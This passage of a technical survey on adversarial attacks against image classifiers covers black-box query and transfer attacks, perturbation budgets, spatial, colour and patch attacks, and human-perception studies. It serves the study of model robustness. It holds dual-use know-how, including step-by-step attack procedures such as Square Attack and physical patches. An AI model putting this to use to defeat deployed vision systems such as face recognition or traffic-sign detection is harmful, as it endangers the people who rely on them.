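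A grey-box attacker, who has partial knowledge of the target model, can train a substitute network and compute gradients on it. An attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights can train a network of the same design. One who knows little about the network but has images from the same distribution as the training data can train the substitute on those images.

In a third case, the attacker knows the classifier but not the filter that cleans images before they reach it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran PGD through a stand-in filter and then tested the images on eight other filters. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The stand-in and target systems shared a classifier, so the result fits grey-box access better than the paper's description of an attack without access to the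 target.

### Score-based attacks

An attacker who can see the model's score for every class can compute the margin loss L (the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class) without access to the weights. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the attacker's task as causing an error with at most n queries and a perturbation no larger than ε.

The obvious substitute for backpropagation is to change one pixel value at a time and see how the loss responds:

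∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small number, and eᵢ is an array with 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. Each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image takes 301,056, and ten steps of PGD would take about three million. The attacker can halve these counts by comparing each changed image with the unchanged one, but that is still far too many queries. *ZOO* (2017) showed that such estimates work in principle. Its attack performed about as well as the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, but needed more iterations.

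Later attacks settle for a rough gradient. The attacker picks a random direction u, which changes all the pixel values at once, and measures the slope along it:

estimate = average over q directions of [L(x + h·u) − L(x)] / h · u

If the q directions are mutually perpendicular, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages q/d, where d is the number of pixel values and a cosine of 1 means perfect alignment. With 100 directions, the cosine is about 0.18 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.026 for a 224 × 224 image. In the second case the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient, but it still points slightly in the gradient's direction, so an attack can make up for the inaccuracy by taking more steps.

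By this measure, random directions are no more informative per query than single pixels. Attacks save queries by choosing better directions. Slopes at neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, as do gradients at successive steps. As *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes, the Bandits attack uses these correlations to get a better estimate from the same number of queries.

Square Attack does not estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search, which in the ℓ∞ version works as follows:

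1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. Shift the values inside it to the limit of the budget, up or down by ε.
3. Query the model, and keep the change only if the loss has improved.
4. Repeat, making the squares smaller on a fixed schedule.

Each trial uses one query. The perturbation uses the full budget throughout, so the attack doesn't waste queries on changes too small to matter. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), the square shape suits networks with convolutional filters, which process small patches of neighbouring pixels. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack.

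*Random Logit Scaling* reports that the strongest score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, compared with thousands for decision-based ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. These figures are only rough guides because they depend on the budget, the model and whether the attack is targeted.

### Decision-based attacks

Many services return only a label. Most small changes to a correctly classified image don't change the label, so the attacker learns nothing from those queries. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that already gets a label the attacker wants and move it closer to the original. An untargeted attacker can make the starting image by adding heavy noise to the original, while a targeted attacker uses a real image of the target class.

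The Boundary Attack, the first of this kind, is a random walk. At each step, the attacker moves the image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original about the same, then moves it slightly towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise, the attacker tries again from the previous one. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticise this method as inefficient because it makes almost no use of earlier queries.

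Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to estimate a gradient direction from labels alone. *Back in Black* (2021) describes the attack in stages. First, the attacker draws a line between the original and the misclassified image and finds where the label changes by binary search. Ten queries locate this point to within about a thousandth of the line's length. At the boundary, small changes do affect the label, so the attacker tries q random ones:

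estimate = average over q directions of sᵢ·uᵢ, where sᵢ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right

This average points roughly straight into the wrong class. The attacker takes a step in that direction, then searches back towards the original image for a new boundary point, which is usually closer than the last one. The attacker repeats these steps until the queries run out.

Estimating the gradient from signs instead of scores loses surprisingly little accuracy. For a sign-based estimate from q perpendicular directions in d dimensions, Xu and colleagues derive an average squared cosine with the true gradient of (1 + 2(q − 1)/π)/d. With 100 directions and a 224 × 224 image, the cosine is about 0.021, compared with 0.026 for scores. The extra queries that decision-based attacks need therefore seem to come mostly from the distant starting point and the repeated boundary searches.

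Xu and colleagues measured how perturbation size changes with the number of queries on Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299 × 299 images. After 2,000 queries, untargeted HopSkipJump perturbations had a mean ℓ2 size of 44.5, the same size as changing every value in the image by about 22/255. After 10,000 queries the mean was 11.7, or about 6/255 per value. Targeted perturbations were larger, with a mean of 33.0 after 10,000 queries and 19.5 after 20,000. An attacker with fewer queries can still cause an error, but the perturbation will be larger.

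### Transfer attacks

The substitute model in a transfer attack can be a public model trained for a similar task. The attacker can also train a substitute on the target's outputs, but this requires querying the target, which using a public model avoids.

The strongest white-box attack does not necessarily transfer best. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for some untargeted attacks. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and differ considerably from convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

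| Attack | Substitute | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Iterative FGSM, ten steps | ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| The same with momentum | ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum with an ensemble | four convolutional networks | 99.4% (in ensemble) | 100% (in ensemble) | 32.2% | 65.3% |
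| Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) | ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Iterative FGSM is PGD without a random start. It is far better than one-step FGSM against the substitute but worse against every other model in the table. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details of the substitute that other models do not share.

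Momentum reduces the problem by averaging over steps. The attacker keeps a running direction g and updates it with each new gradient:

g ← μ·g + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

Each step then follows sign(g), and μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. Directions that persist across steps accumulate in g, while fluctuations tend to cancel.

In an ensemble attack, the attacker combines the scores, probabilities or losses of several substitute models and follows the gradient of the combination. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), for example, averages the scores of two networks. In the table, the success rate on both transformers more than doubles when the attacker uses four substitutes instead of one.

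OPS, the strongest attack in the table, averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the computation. This takes much more computing, and Wang, Ge and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computing their attacks use.

The benchmark's figures for a model with adversarial training are harder to interpret. Nearly all the untargeted attacks scored between 40% and 50% against it, whether they were strong or weak elsewhere. The success formula counts every wrong label, including those on images that the model misclassified before the attack, so ordinary error probably accounts for much of that 40%.

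Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoided this by using 500 images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly. They also varied the budget. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and three newer networks as targets, OPS again transferred best:

| Goal | Budget | Average transfer success, best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 16/255 | 71.9% |
| Untargeted | 4/255 | 14.3% |
| Targeted | 16/255 | 11.7% |
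| Targeted | 4/255 | 0.3% |

At 4/255, untargeted OPS still succeeded on 96.4% of the images when the target was the substitute itself. The transfer rate is therefore low because the attacker lacks access to the target, and must change the image more to compensate.

### Why errors transfer

The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task learn similar class boundaries. Their gradients then point in partly similar directions, so a step that raises one model's loss also raises the other's. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies that found overlapping boundaries, as well as work identifying the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity as two factors in transfer. A related idea is that networks rely on patterns in the training images that predict the label but mean nothing to people. If two networks rely on the same patterns, a perturbation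 that changes them could fool both.

Similar architecture is a weaker explanation for why attacks transfer between models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD images made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one only 0.4% of the time, and images made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. The robust network's resistance to attack partly explains the 0.4% rate, since even a direct PGD attack on it succeeded only 32.2% of the time. Resistance does not explain the 5.6% rate, because a direct PGD attack on the ordinary network succeeded every time.

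They suggest instead that robust models are sensitive to the same regions of an image. Among four robust classifiers of different designs, plain PGD had a transfer rate of 5.8%, close to the 5.9% for OPS. This fits their view that how similar the models are matters more than how sophisticated the attack is, but the rates are too low to be strong evidence.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also argue that some apparent transfer is just damage to the image. At 16/255, a perturbation may disrupt the image enough to confuse many models, even if they share no weakness. The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% at the smaller budget is consistent with this but does not prove it, because a smaller step in a truly shared direction would also cross fewer decision boundaries.

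The flatness explanation concerns individual adversarial examples. An example is more likely to work on both the substitute and the target if the substitute's loss stays high over a wide area around the altered image. If the loss is high only in a narrow region, a slightly different model may have its peak elsewhere, and the attack then fails. MEF searches for flat areas of high loss and had the highest average success of the gradient-based methods in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. Flatness and shared boundaries are compatible explanations, since a flat region on the substitute is useful only if the target has errors nearby.

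Researchers also disagree about whether robust models make better substitutes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that they do. At 16/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that plain PGD attacks transferred to ordinary models 78.5% of the time from a robust Swin network and 6.2% of the time from an ordinary ResNet-50. But *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy and found that a higher rank did not predict better transfer. These results may be compatible if some robustness makes a substitute more useful but differences among already robust models matter little.

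### Why targeted errors transfer less

A targeted transfer attack must move the image into a chosen class, not just out of the correct one, on a model the attacker has never seen. Even if two models have the same boundary for "panda", they may disagree on whether the class across it is "gibbon" or "sloth bear".

In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, OPS fooled VGG-16 in 98.8% of untargeted attacks and 19.7% of targeted ones. On ViT, the corresponding rates were 90.6% and 13.0%. The targeted attacks had 300 steps instead of ten, so a lack of steps is unlikely to explain their lower success. Learn to Transform did much better, with targeted success of 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT, but it stayed below 3% on four of the five defended models. Most other targeted attacks were also near zero on those four, though OPS reached 36% to 49%.

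### Queries guided by a substitute model

A substitute can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that decision-based attacks without substitutes often start in a poor direction and have trouble improving it with fewer than 100 queries. Using fewer queries also saves the attacker money and makes query monitoring less likely to detect the attack.

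Xu and colleagues compared two versions of the same decision-based attack. ARS-OPT tests only random directions, while PARS-OPT also tests the gradient directions of substitute models. The target's labels determine how far to follow each direction, so a poor substitute wastes a few queries but does not ruin the attack. These are the mean ℓ2 sizes on Inception-v4:

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
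|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT, no substitute | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |

The untargeted attacker with two substitutes does about as well with 2,000 queries as the attacker without them does with 10,000. The advantage is smaller for targeted attacks and almost disappears by 20,000 queries, as one might expect given that targeted errors transfer poorly.

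Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if its ℓ2 size was no larger than that of changing every pixel value by 8/255. After 10,000 queries, the success rate was 30.7% without substitute models and 78.8% with two.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, used a substitute model to narrow the search. They note that a classifier with k classes has k score gradients at any image. Every loss gradient at that image is a weighted sum of these, so it lies in a space of at most k dimensions. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528. An attacker who knew this space could avoid wasting queries on directions outside it.

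Black-box attackers do not know it, so Liu and colleagues approximated it in three steps:

1. They computed gradients on a public reference network for up to 9,000 auxiliary images, giving more weight to the parts that mattered most to the network's decisions.
2. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, on these gradients.
3. During the attack, they drew short random vectors and used the decoder half to expand them into full-size directions to test.

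They tested this with HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50 classifier for CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. The ordinary attack took about 10,000 queries to lower robust accuracy to 66% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, while the attack with the narrowed search took fewer than 1,000. The median perturbation shrank from 2.64 to 0.82 for HopSkipJump and from 11.18 to 2.73 for the score-based Bandits attack.

The bird classifier was a favourable case. The median HopSkipJump perturbation fell only from 2.94 to about 2.5 on a car dataset, and from 1.63 to about 1.1 on an ImageNet transformer. Most of the tests used just 100 images per model.

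The theory also explains less than it seems to, because it applies to the gradients at one image, and the relevant space changes from image to image. When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to find a small linear space, the attack did about as well as the ordinary one. The improvement therefore seems to depend on what the autoencoder learns about typical gradients, not just on searching fewer dimensions.

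This knowledge carries over between quite different kinds of images. The ordinary attack on a bird classifier trained from scratch had a median perturbation of 1.81. The narrowed search reduced this to 0.58 when the auxiliary images were general photographs, and to 0.75 when they were photographs of human faces.

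## Attacks classified by the size and shape of the change

An attacker's knowledge of the model determines how to search for a perturbation, and the budget determines where to search. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, treat the budget as a set: for each original image, it contains every image that the attacker may submit instead. For a norm budget, the set is:

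S(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1 }

A set can also do without a norm. "All rotations of x by up to 7.5 degrees" is just as precise. These are the common types:

| Type | Images the attacker may use | Appearance of the change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ℓ∞ | every value stays within ε of the original | fine grain everywhere | PGD |
| Dense, ℓ2 | the change has Euclidean length at most ε | grain, stronger in some places | Carlini–Wagner |
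| Sparse, ℓ1 | the absolute changes add up to at most ε | scattered specks | APGD for ℓ1 |
| Sparse, ℓ0 | at most k pixels change, by any amount | a few bright or dark dots | one-pixel attack |
| Spatial | small rotations, shifts or warps | slight tilt or ripple | StAdv |
| Colour | one smooth function recolours all pixels | different tint | ReColorAdv |
| Diffusion-based | images that a generative model can produce near the original | altered textures and details | latent-space attacks |
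| Universal | one δ for many images | the same faint pattern on each | universal perturbation |
| Patch | any change inside one small region | a sticker | adversarial patch |
| Physical | printed patterns or object surfaces | an odd print or texture | averaging over viewpoints |

### How the norm shapes the noise

Suppose an attacker knows the slopes g = ∇ₓJ and treats the loss as linear. The attacker then wants to make g·δ as large as possible. Ignoring the limits of 0 and 1, the best perturbation for each norm is:

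| Budget | Best perturbation | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | move every value by ε, following the sign of its slope | ε · ‖g‖₁ |
| ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε | move each value in proportion to its slope | ε · ‖g‖₂ |
| ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε | spend all of ε on the value with the steepest slope | ε · ‖g‖∞ |

For three values with slopes of 4, 2 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ attacker moves all three by 0.1. The ℓ2 attacker moves them by about 0.087, 0.044 and 0.022. The ℓ1 attacker moves only the first. On a real image, an ℓ∞ attack therefore adds grain even to flat areas such as sky, while an ℓ2 attack concentrates on the pixels the network is most sensitive to. With a larger budget, an ℓ1 attacker pushes the first value to black or white, then moves on to the next steepest. Each value can change by at most 1, so an attacker who uses a full budget of 12 changes at least 12 values.

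The one-pixel attack is the extreme case of an ℓ0 budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each of which can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible changes. That is too many to try, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of such a large change to a pixel. The attacker therefore uses an evolutionary search, which starts from random guesses of position and colour, combines them into new guesses and keeps those that most reduce the score of the correct class. This requires only the model's scores. The changed pixel is easy to see in a 32 × 32 picture but easy to miss in a 224 × 224 photograph, where it is one of 50,176 pixels.

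Concentrated and evenly spread noise can become visible at very different ℓ∞ sizes. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimates from sample images that sign noise, which is evenly spread, becomes visible when the largest change reaches about 15 of 255 brightness levels, while the more concentrated L-BFGS noise becomes visible at about 100. In ℓ1 norm per pixel, the threshold is about 15 for both. These estimates are the researchers' own impressions, but they suggest that the largest single change is a poor guide to visibility when the noise is uneven.

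### Converting between norms and resolutions

A perturbation that changes all n values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√n and an ℓ1 norm of εn.

| Budget | CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072) | ImageNet at 224 × 224 (n = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 on every value | ℓ2 = 0.87 | ℓ2 = 6.1 |
| 8/255 on every value | ℓ2 = 1.74 | ℓ2 = 12.2 |
| ℓ2 = 0.5, spread evenly | 2.3/255 per value | 0.33/255 per value |

The usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but it allows a perturbation 3.5 times as long in ℓ2. Much of this is because ImageNet images are larger. Enlarging a 32 × 32 picture to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel in a 7 × 7 block leaves the ℓ∞ size of its perturbation unchanged, but multiplies the ℓ2 length by 7 and the ℓ1 and ℓ0 sizes by 49. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to 3.5 on the larger image.

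An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph changes each value by a third of a brightness level, and rounding the image to whole levels erases that change. To keep the change in a saved file, the attacker would have to concentrate it in fewer values, for example by moving about 16,000 of them by one level each.

On CIFAR-10, the standard ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 each allow changes that the other does not. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by half the brightness range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, while an ℓ2 attacker can change at most 254 of them by that much. A model's robust accuracy under one limit therefore does not determine its robust accuracy under the other.

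The size of a given ε also depends on the scale of the pixel values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a CIFAR-10 attack with ε = 0.1, but the images were preprocessed and their values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this ε is not equivalent to 25.5/255.

### Where 8/255, 4/255 and 0.5 came from

The first argument for a specific ε was based on how images are stored. Ordinary image files discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not react to changes below that precision. Their panda picture used ε = 0.007, the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the number scale used by GoogLeNet, the network they attacked. They used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, arguing that nearly all its pixels are either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits.

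The standard budgets are well above one brightness level. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let each pixel change by up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range on MNIST. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, but they took the ℓ∞ set from earlier work, reported no test on people, and left better notions of similarity to future research.

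They did identify an upper limit of ε = 0.5, above which an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey and no classifier can do better than guess. An earlier paper had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but it had tested its model only with FGSM. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the same training method stopped working on MNIST above ε = 0.3, where the distortion is also "clearly perceptible". The limit of 0.3 may therefore have been chosen as much because training failed above it as because people can see larger changes.

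The RobustBench ranking turned these numbers into standards. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets. They used thresholds "established in the literature", assuming that the true label should stay the same within them, and did not derive 4/255 or 0.5. The fixed values are conventions that serve the ranking's purpose of making models comparable.

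Other researchers chose their budgets in a similar way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, describes the ε of FGSM as small enough "to be undetectable", which is an assumption about observers. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 widely cited ones that used pixel norms. About half of the 27 used them because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

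### What people noticed at these budgets

Later tests on people gave mixed results. For *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), online workers saw an ImageNet photograph and its attacked version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them. They called the pair "different" 7% of the time at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs "different", so 4/255 was close to invisible under these conditions.

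People were much better at spotting attacks in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), a study of 330 people who judged 224 × 224 photographs of birds. A majority identified the attacked images at 4/255, and over 80% did at 8/255. The participants had seen examples of the noise beforehand, and each bird appeared in one clean and four attacked versions, which made comparison easier. The paper concludes that 8/255 may be too noticeable for a truly successful attack. Together, the two studies show that whether people notice an attack depends strongly on what they know and how long they look.

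Many of the transfer attacks in the previous section used a budget of 16/255, which is harder to call invisible. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) had 36 people rate the difference between original and attacked images from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The mean rating was below 2 for budgets of up to 8 levels and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, uses budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels and explicitly avoids calling any of them imperceptible.

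None of these studies used CIFAR-10, the dataset for which Mądry and colleagues chose 8/255. At CIFAR-10's resolution, a change of that size can put an image's correct label in doubt. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that a leading robust model misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled each attacked image. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the model.

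The three raters, a small and possibly biased sample from the research team, were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean versions. The attack therefore made the images harder for them to classify, although some may have been ambiguous already. So a norm budget of 8/255 does not guarantee the fourth condition for an adversarial example, that the true label stays the same.

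### When pixel distance and appearance disagree

An image can be far from the original in pixel distance and still look the same. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. In a 32 × 32 colour image, that is an ℓ2 distance of 55.4, the largest possible, yet people would see the same stripes. The effect is smaller in real photographs, but *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation or shift can have a large ℓp distance while being almost indistinguishable to people.

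The same paper points out that small changes in the right place, such as removing an important edge, can greatly change what people see. Erasing the top bar of a handwritten 7 turns it into a 1. If the bar covers 25 fully inked pixels, the ℓ2 distance is 5, which is less than the 8.4 produced by changing all 784 values of an MNIST image by the standard 0.3.

Sen and colleagues measured the mismatch between ℓp norms and visibility with 42 participants, who strengthened a change step by step until they could just notice it. In one test, the change altered the red component of 288 pixels in a photograph of a cat. The typical participant first noticed it at 62 brightness levels when the pixels were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. For a change of a given strength, every ℓp norm has the same value in both arrangements, so none can predict this difference.

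Participants noticed PGD noise on a photograph of a macaw at an ℓ2 distance of about 1,049, or two levels per value, on the 0–255 scale. They did not notice a uniform shift of every value towards mid-grey until the distance reached about 4,402, or 8.5 levels per value.

This mismatch is the main reason for studying unrestricted attacks, which have no ℓp limit on pixel changes. The name is misleading because these attacks usually have other limits, such as a maximum angle of rotation. They must still preserve the true label, but there is no pixel limit to help ensure this, so researchers need other evidence, preferably from people, that the picture still shows the same thing.

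### Rotations, shifts and warps

A spatial attack moves pixels and leaves their colours mostly unchanged. For each pixel of the new image, the attacker specifies a point in the original from which to take the colour. The point usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest ones. Because this blending, called bilinear interpolation, has a usable gradient, the attacker can optimise the positions with PGD.

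For CIFAR-10, Jordan and colleagues limited rotations to 7.5 degrees, shifts to 3.2 pixels and warps to 1.6 pixels. Shifts and rotations need very few parameters. A warp, as in the StAdv attack, moves each pixel by its own horizontal and vertical amounts, so a 32 × 32 image needs 2,048 parameters.

Warps work best along edges, where neighbouring pixels may have very different colours. They do almost nothing to a flat background, because its neighbouring pixels look alike. Additive noise can alter a flat area but makes only small changes at a sharp edge. Jordan and colleagues proved that, for images with both edges and flat areas, combining noise with warping can produce altered images that neither can produce alone.

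### Recolouring and diffusion-based edits

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) presented ReColorAdv, an attack that changes colours with a single function for the whole image. Two identical red pixels must therefore become the same new colour, whereas additive noise can change them differently. This preserves shading and outlines, so Laidlaw and Feizi argued that the changes can be larger before people notice.

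ReColorAdv treats each colour as a point in a three-dimensional space and lays a grid over that space. PGD moves the grid points, and the colours between them shift by interpolation. The attack limits how far each colour component can change and uses a penalty to keep similar colours moving in similar directions. Using red, green and blue values as the three dimensions produced bright green blotches in one picture, while using CIELUV, a space in which distance roughly matches perceived colour difference, gave a more natural image. The attack cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%.

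People notice recolouring when they compare a recoloured image with the original. In the study for *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, workers called 14% of the ReColorAdv pairs "different" at a colour limit of 0.03, 42% at 0.06 and 75% at 0.12. At 0.06, recolouring was about as visible as ℓ∞ noise of 8/255.

Whether the altered picture looks fake is a separate matter. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 workers saw an original and an attacked image together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the attacked image 47.6% of the time for a colour attack and 43.3% for a texture attack, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. This realism may be all an attacker needs if the victims never see the original.

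Diffusion-based edits go further and regenerate parts of the picture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it can create a new image by starting from noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. An attacker can encode a photograph in the model's internal representation, z₀, and search nearby for a version that the classifier gets wrong:

S(x) = { G(z) : ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ r }

G turns a representation back into an image, and r limits how far the attacker may move. Guo and colleagues call attacks on internal representations latent-space attacks, and distinguish them from attacks in which the attacker trains a generative model to produce deceptive images directly. In both cases, the changes tend to look like natural detail, such as different fur or a new background texture, because the generator has learned from real pictures.

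ImageNet has separate classes for "tabby" and "tiger cat", so editing a cat's stripes might change the correct label as well as the classifier's prediction. The limit r does not prevent this, because it restricts distance in the generator's representation, and that distance has no fixed relation to the object's identity.

### Universal perturbations and patches

A universal perturbation is a single change δ, within a norm budget, that causes errors on as many images as possible, whereas in the attacks so far the attacker computes a new change for each image. In a standard method, the attacker goes through a sample of images one by one. Whenever the current δ fails on an image, the attacker uses DeepFool to find the extra change needed, adds it to δ, and shrinks the total to fit the budget. After several rounds, the attacker can add δ to new photographs without further computation. Finding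 a universal perturbation is harder than attacking one image, because a change that works on one photograph may not work on another.

Assion and colleagues place a third option, the contextual perturbation, between the two. It has to work only in certain situations, such as traffic scenes on snowy or rainy days.

An adversarial patch also works on many images, but it gives up on being faint. The attacker may set every pixel inside a small region freely and may change nothing outside it:

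x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

The mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and p is the patch. To make one patch work on many images, the attacker optimises p over many photographs, pasting it in at random positions, sizes and angles. On a 224 × 224 image, a 50 × 50 patch covers 5% of the area, but its ℓ2 distance can reach 86.6, about 14 times the distance produced by changing every value by 4/255. People see the patch at once, but the image's correct label stays the same because most of the object remains visible, and an observer may take the patch for an ordinary sticker. Certified patch defences rely on the patch covering only a small area.

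Croce and colleagues did not include patches or other sparse changes in the original RobustBench, but named them as possible additions. A high rank in its original ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tables is therefore not evidence that a classifier can resist an adversarial sticker.

### Physical objects

An attacker usually cannot set a camera system's pixel values directly, and has to print a pattern or alter an object instead. The angle, distance, lighting and printer all affect the image that reaches the classifier, so a perturbation computed for one photograph often fails.

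The usual remedy is to average over them, a method called expectation over transformation:

maximise the average over t of J(t(x + δ), y), with x + δ in the allowed set

Each t is a random simulated condition, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or, for a solid object, a rendering from a different viewpoint. At every step the attacker samples several conditions, computes a gradient for each and follows the average. Suppose one change to the surface has a slope of +3 from the front and −3 from the side, and another has a slope of +1 from both. The first averages 0 and the second +1, so the attacker uses the second. Croce and Hein similarly averaged gradients to attack randomised defences.

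Guo and colleagues list printed patches, spectacle frames that fool face recognition, and textures for three-dimensional objects as examples of physical attacks. These attacks generally need bold patterns, because a change can affect the result only if the camera captures it. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that large, uniform colour changes might also suit physical objects, because noise in the environment could obscure small changes to individual pixels.

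## Measuring whether people notice the change

Researchers use "imperceptible" for at least four different things, and an attack can pass one of these tests and fail another.

| Question | What participants see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Can people tell the two images apart? | the original and the altered image, together or in turn | whether they differ, or by how much |
| Does the altered image look altered by itself? | one image | whether someone has modified it |
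| Do people still give the same label? | one image | what it shows |
| Does the change bias people without their noticing? | one or two altered images | which class fits better |

A recoloured photograph can fail the side-by-side test and still look natural by itself. The labelling test is the only one of the four that every adversarial example has to pass. Unnoticed bias is the hardest to establish, because a study would have to measure both what people chose and whether they saw the change.

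### Why equal changes are not equally visible

The eye responds more to ratios of light than to differences. On a standard screen, raising a dark grey pixel from level 20 to level 28 increases its light output by about two thirds, while raising a light grey pixel from 200 to 208 increases it by only about 9%. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, noticed that some of their attacks exploited dark regions, where a small change can look larger.

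Texture hides noise. Grain that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in grass, where neighbouring pixels already differ.

Colour affects how visible a change is because the three channels contribute unequally to brightness. On a standard screen, green supplies about 72% of the luminance of white, red 21% and blue 7%. Changing all three channels of a pixel is also easier to see than changing one. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the typical participant first noticed changes to 288 red values in a panda photograph when the changes reached 57.5 brightness levels. When the 288 altered values were spread across all three channels of 96 pixels, the threshold fell to 31.

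A change with a visible outline is also easier to spot. Participants noticed a shift of 6 levels in a central square of the panda picture, but a shift of the whole picture had to reach 9.5 levels before they noticed it, even though the square contained only 11% of the values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

### What the automatic measures compare

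Running a study for every attack is slow, so researchers usually calculate a distance instead.

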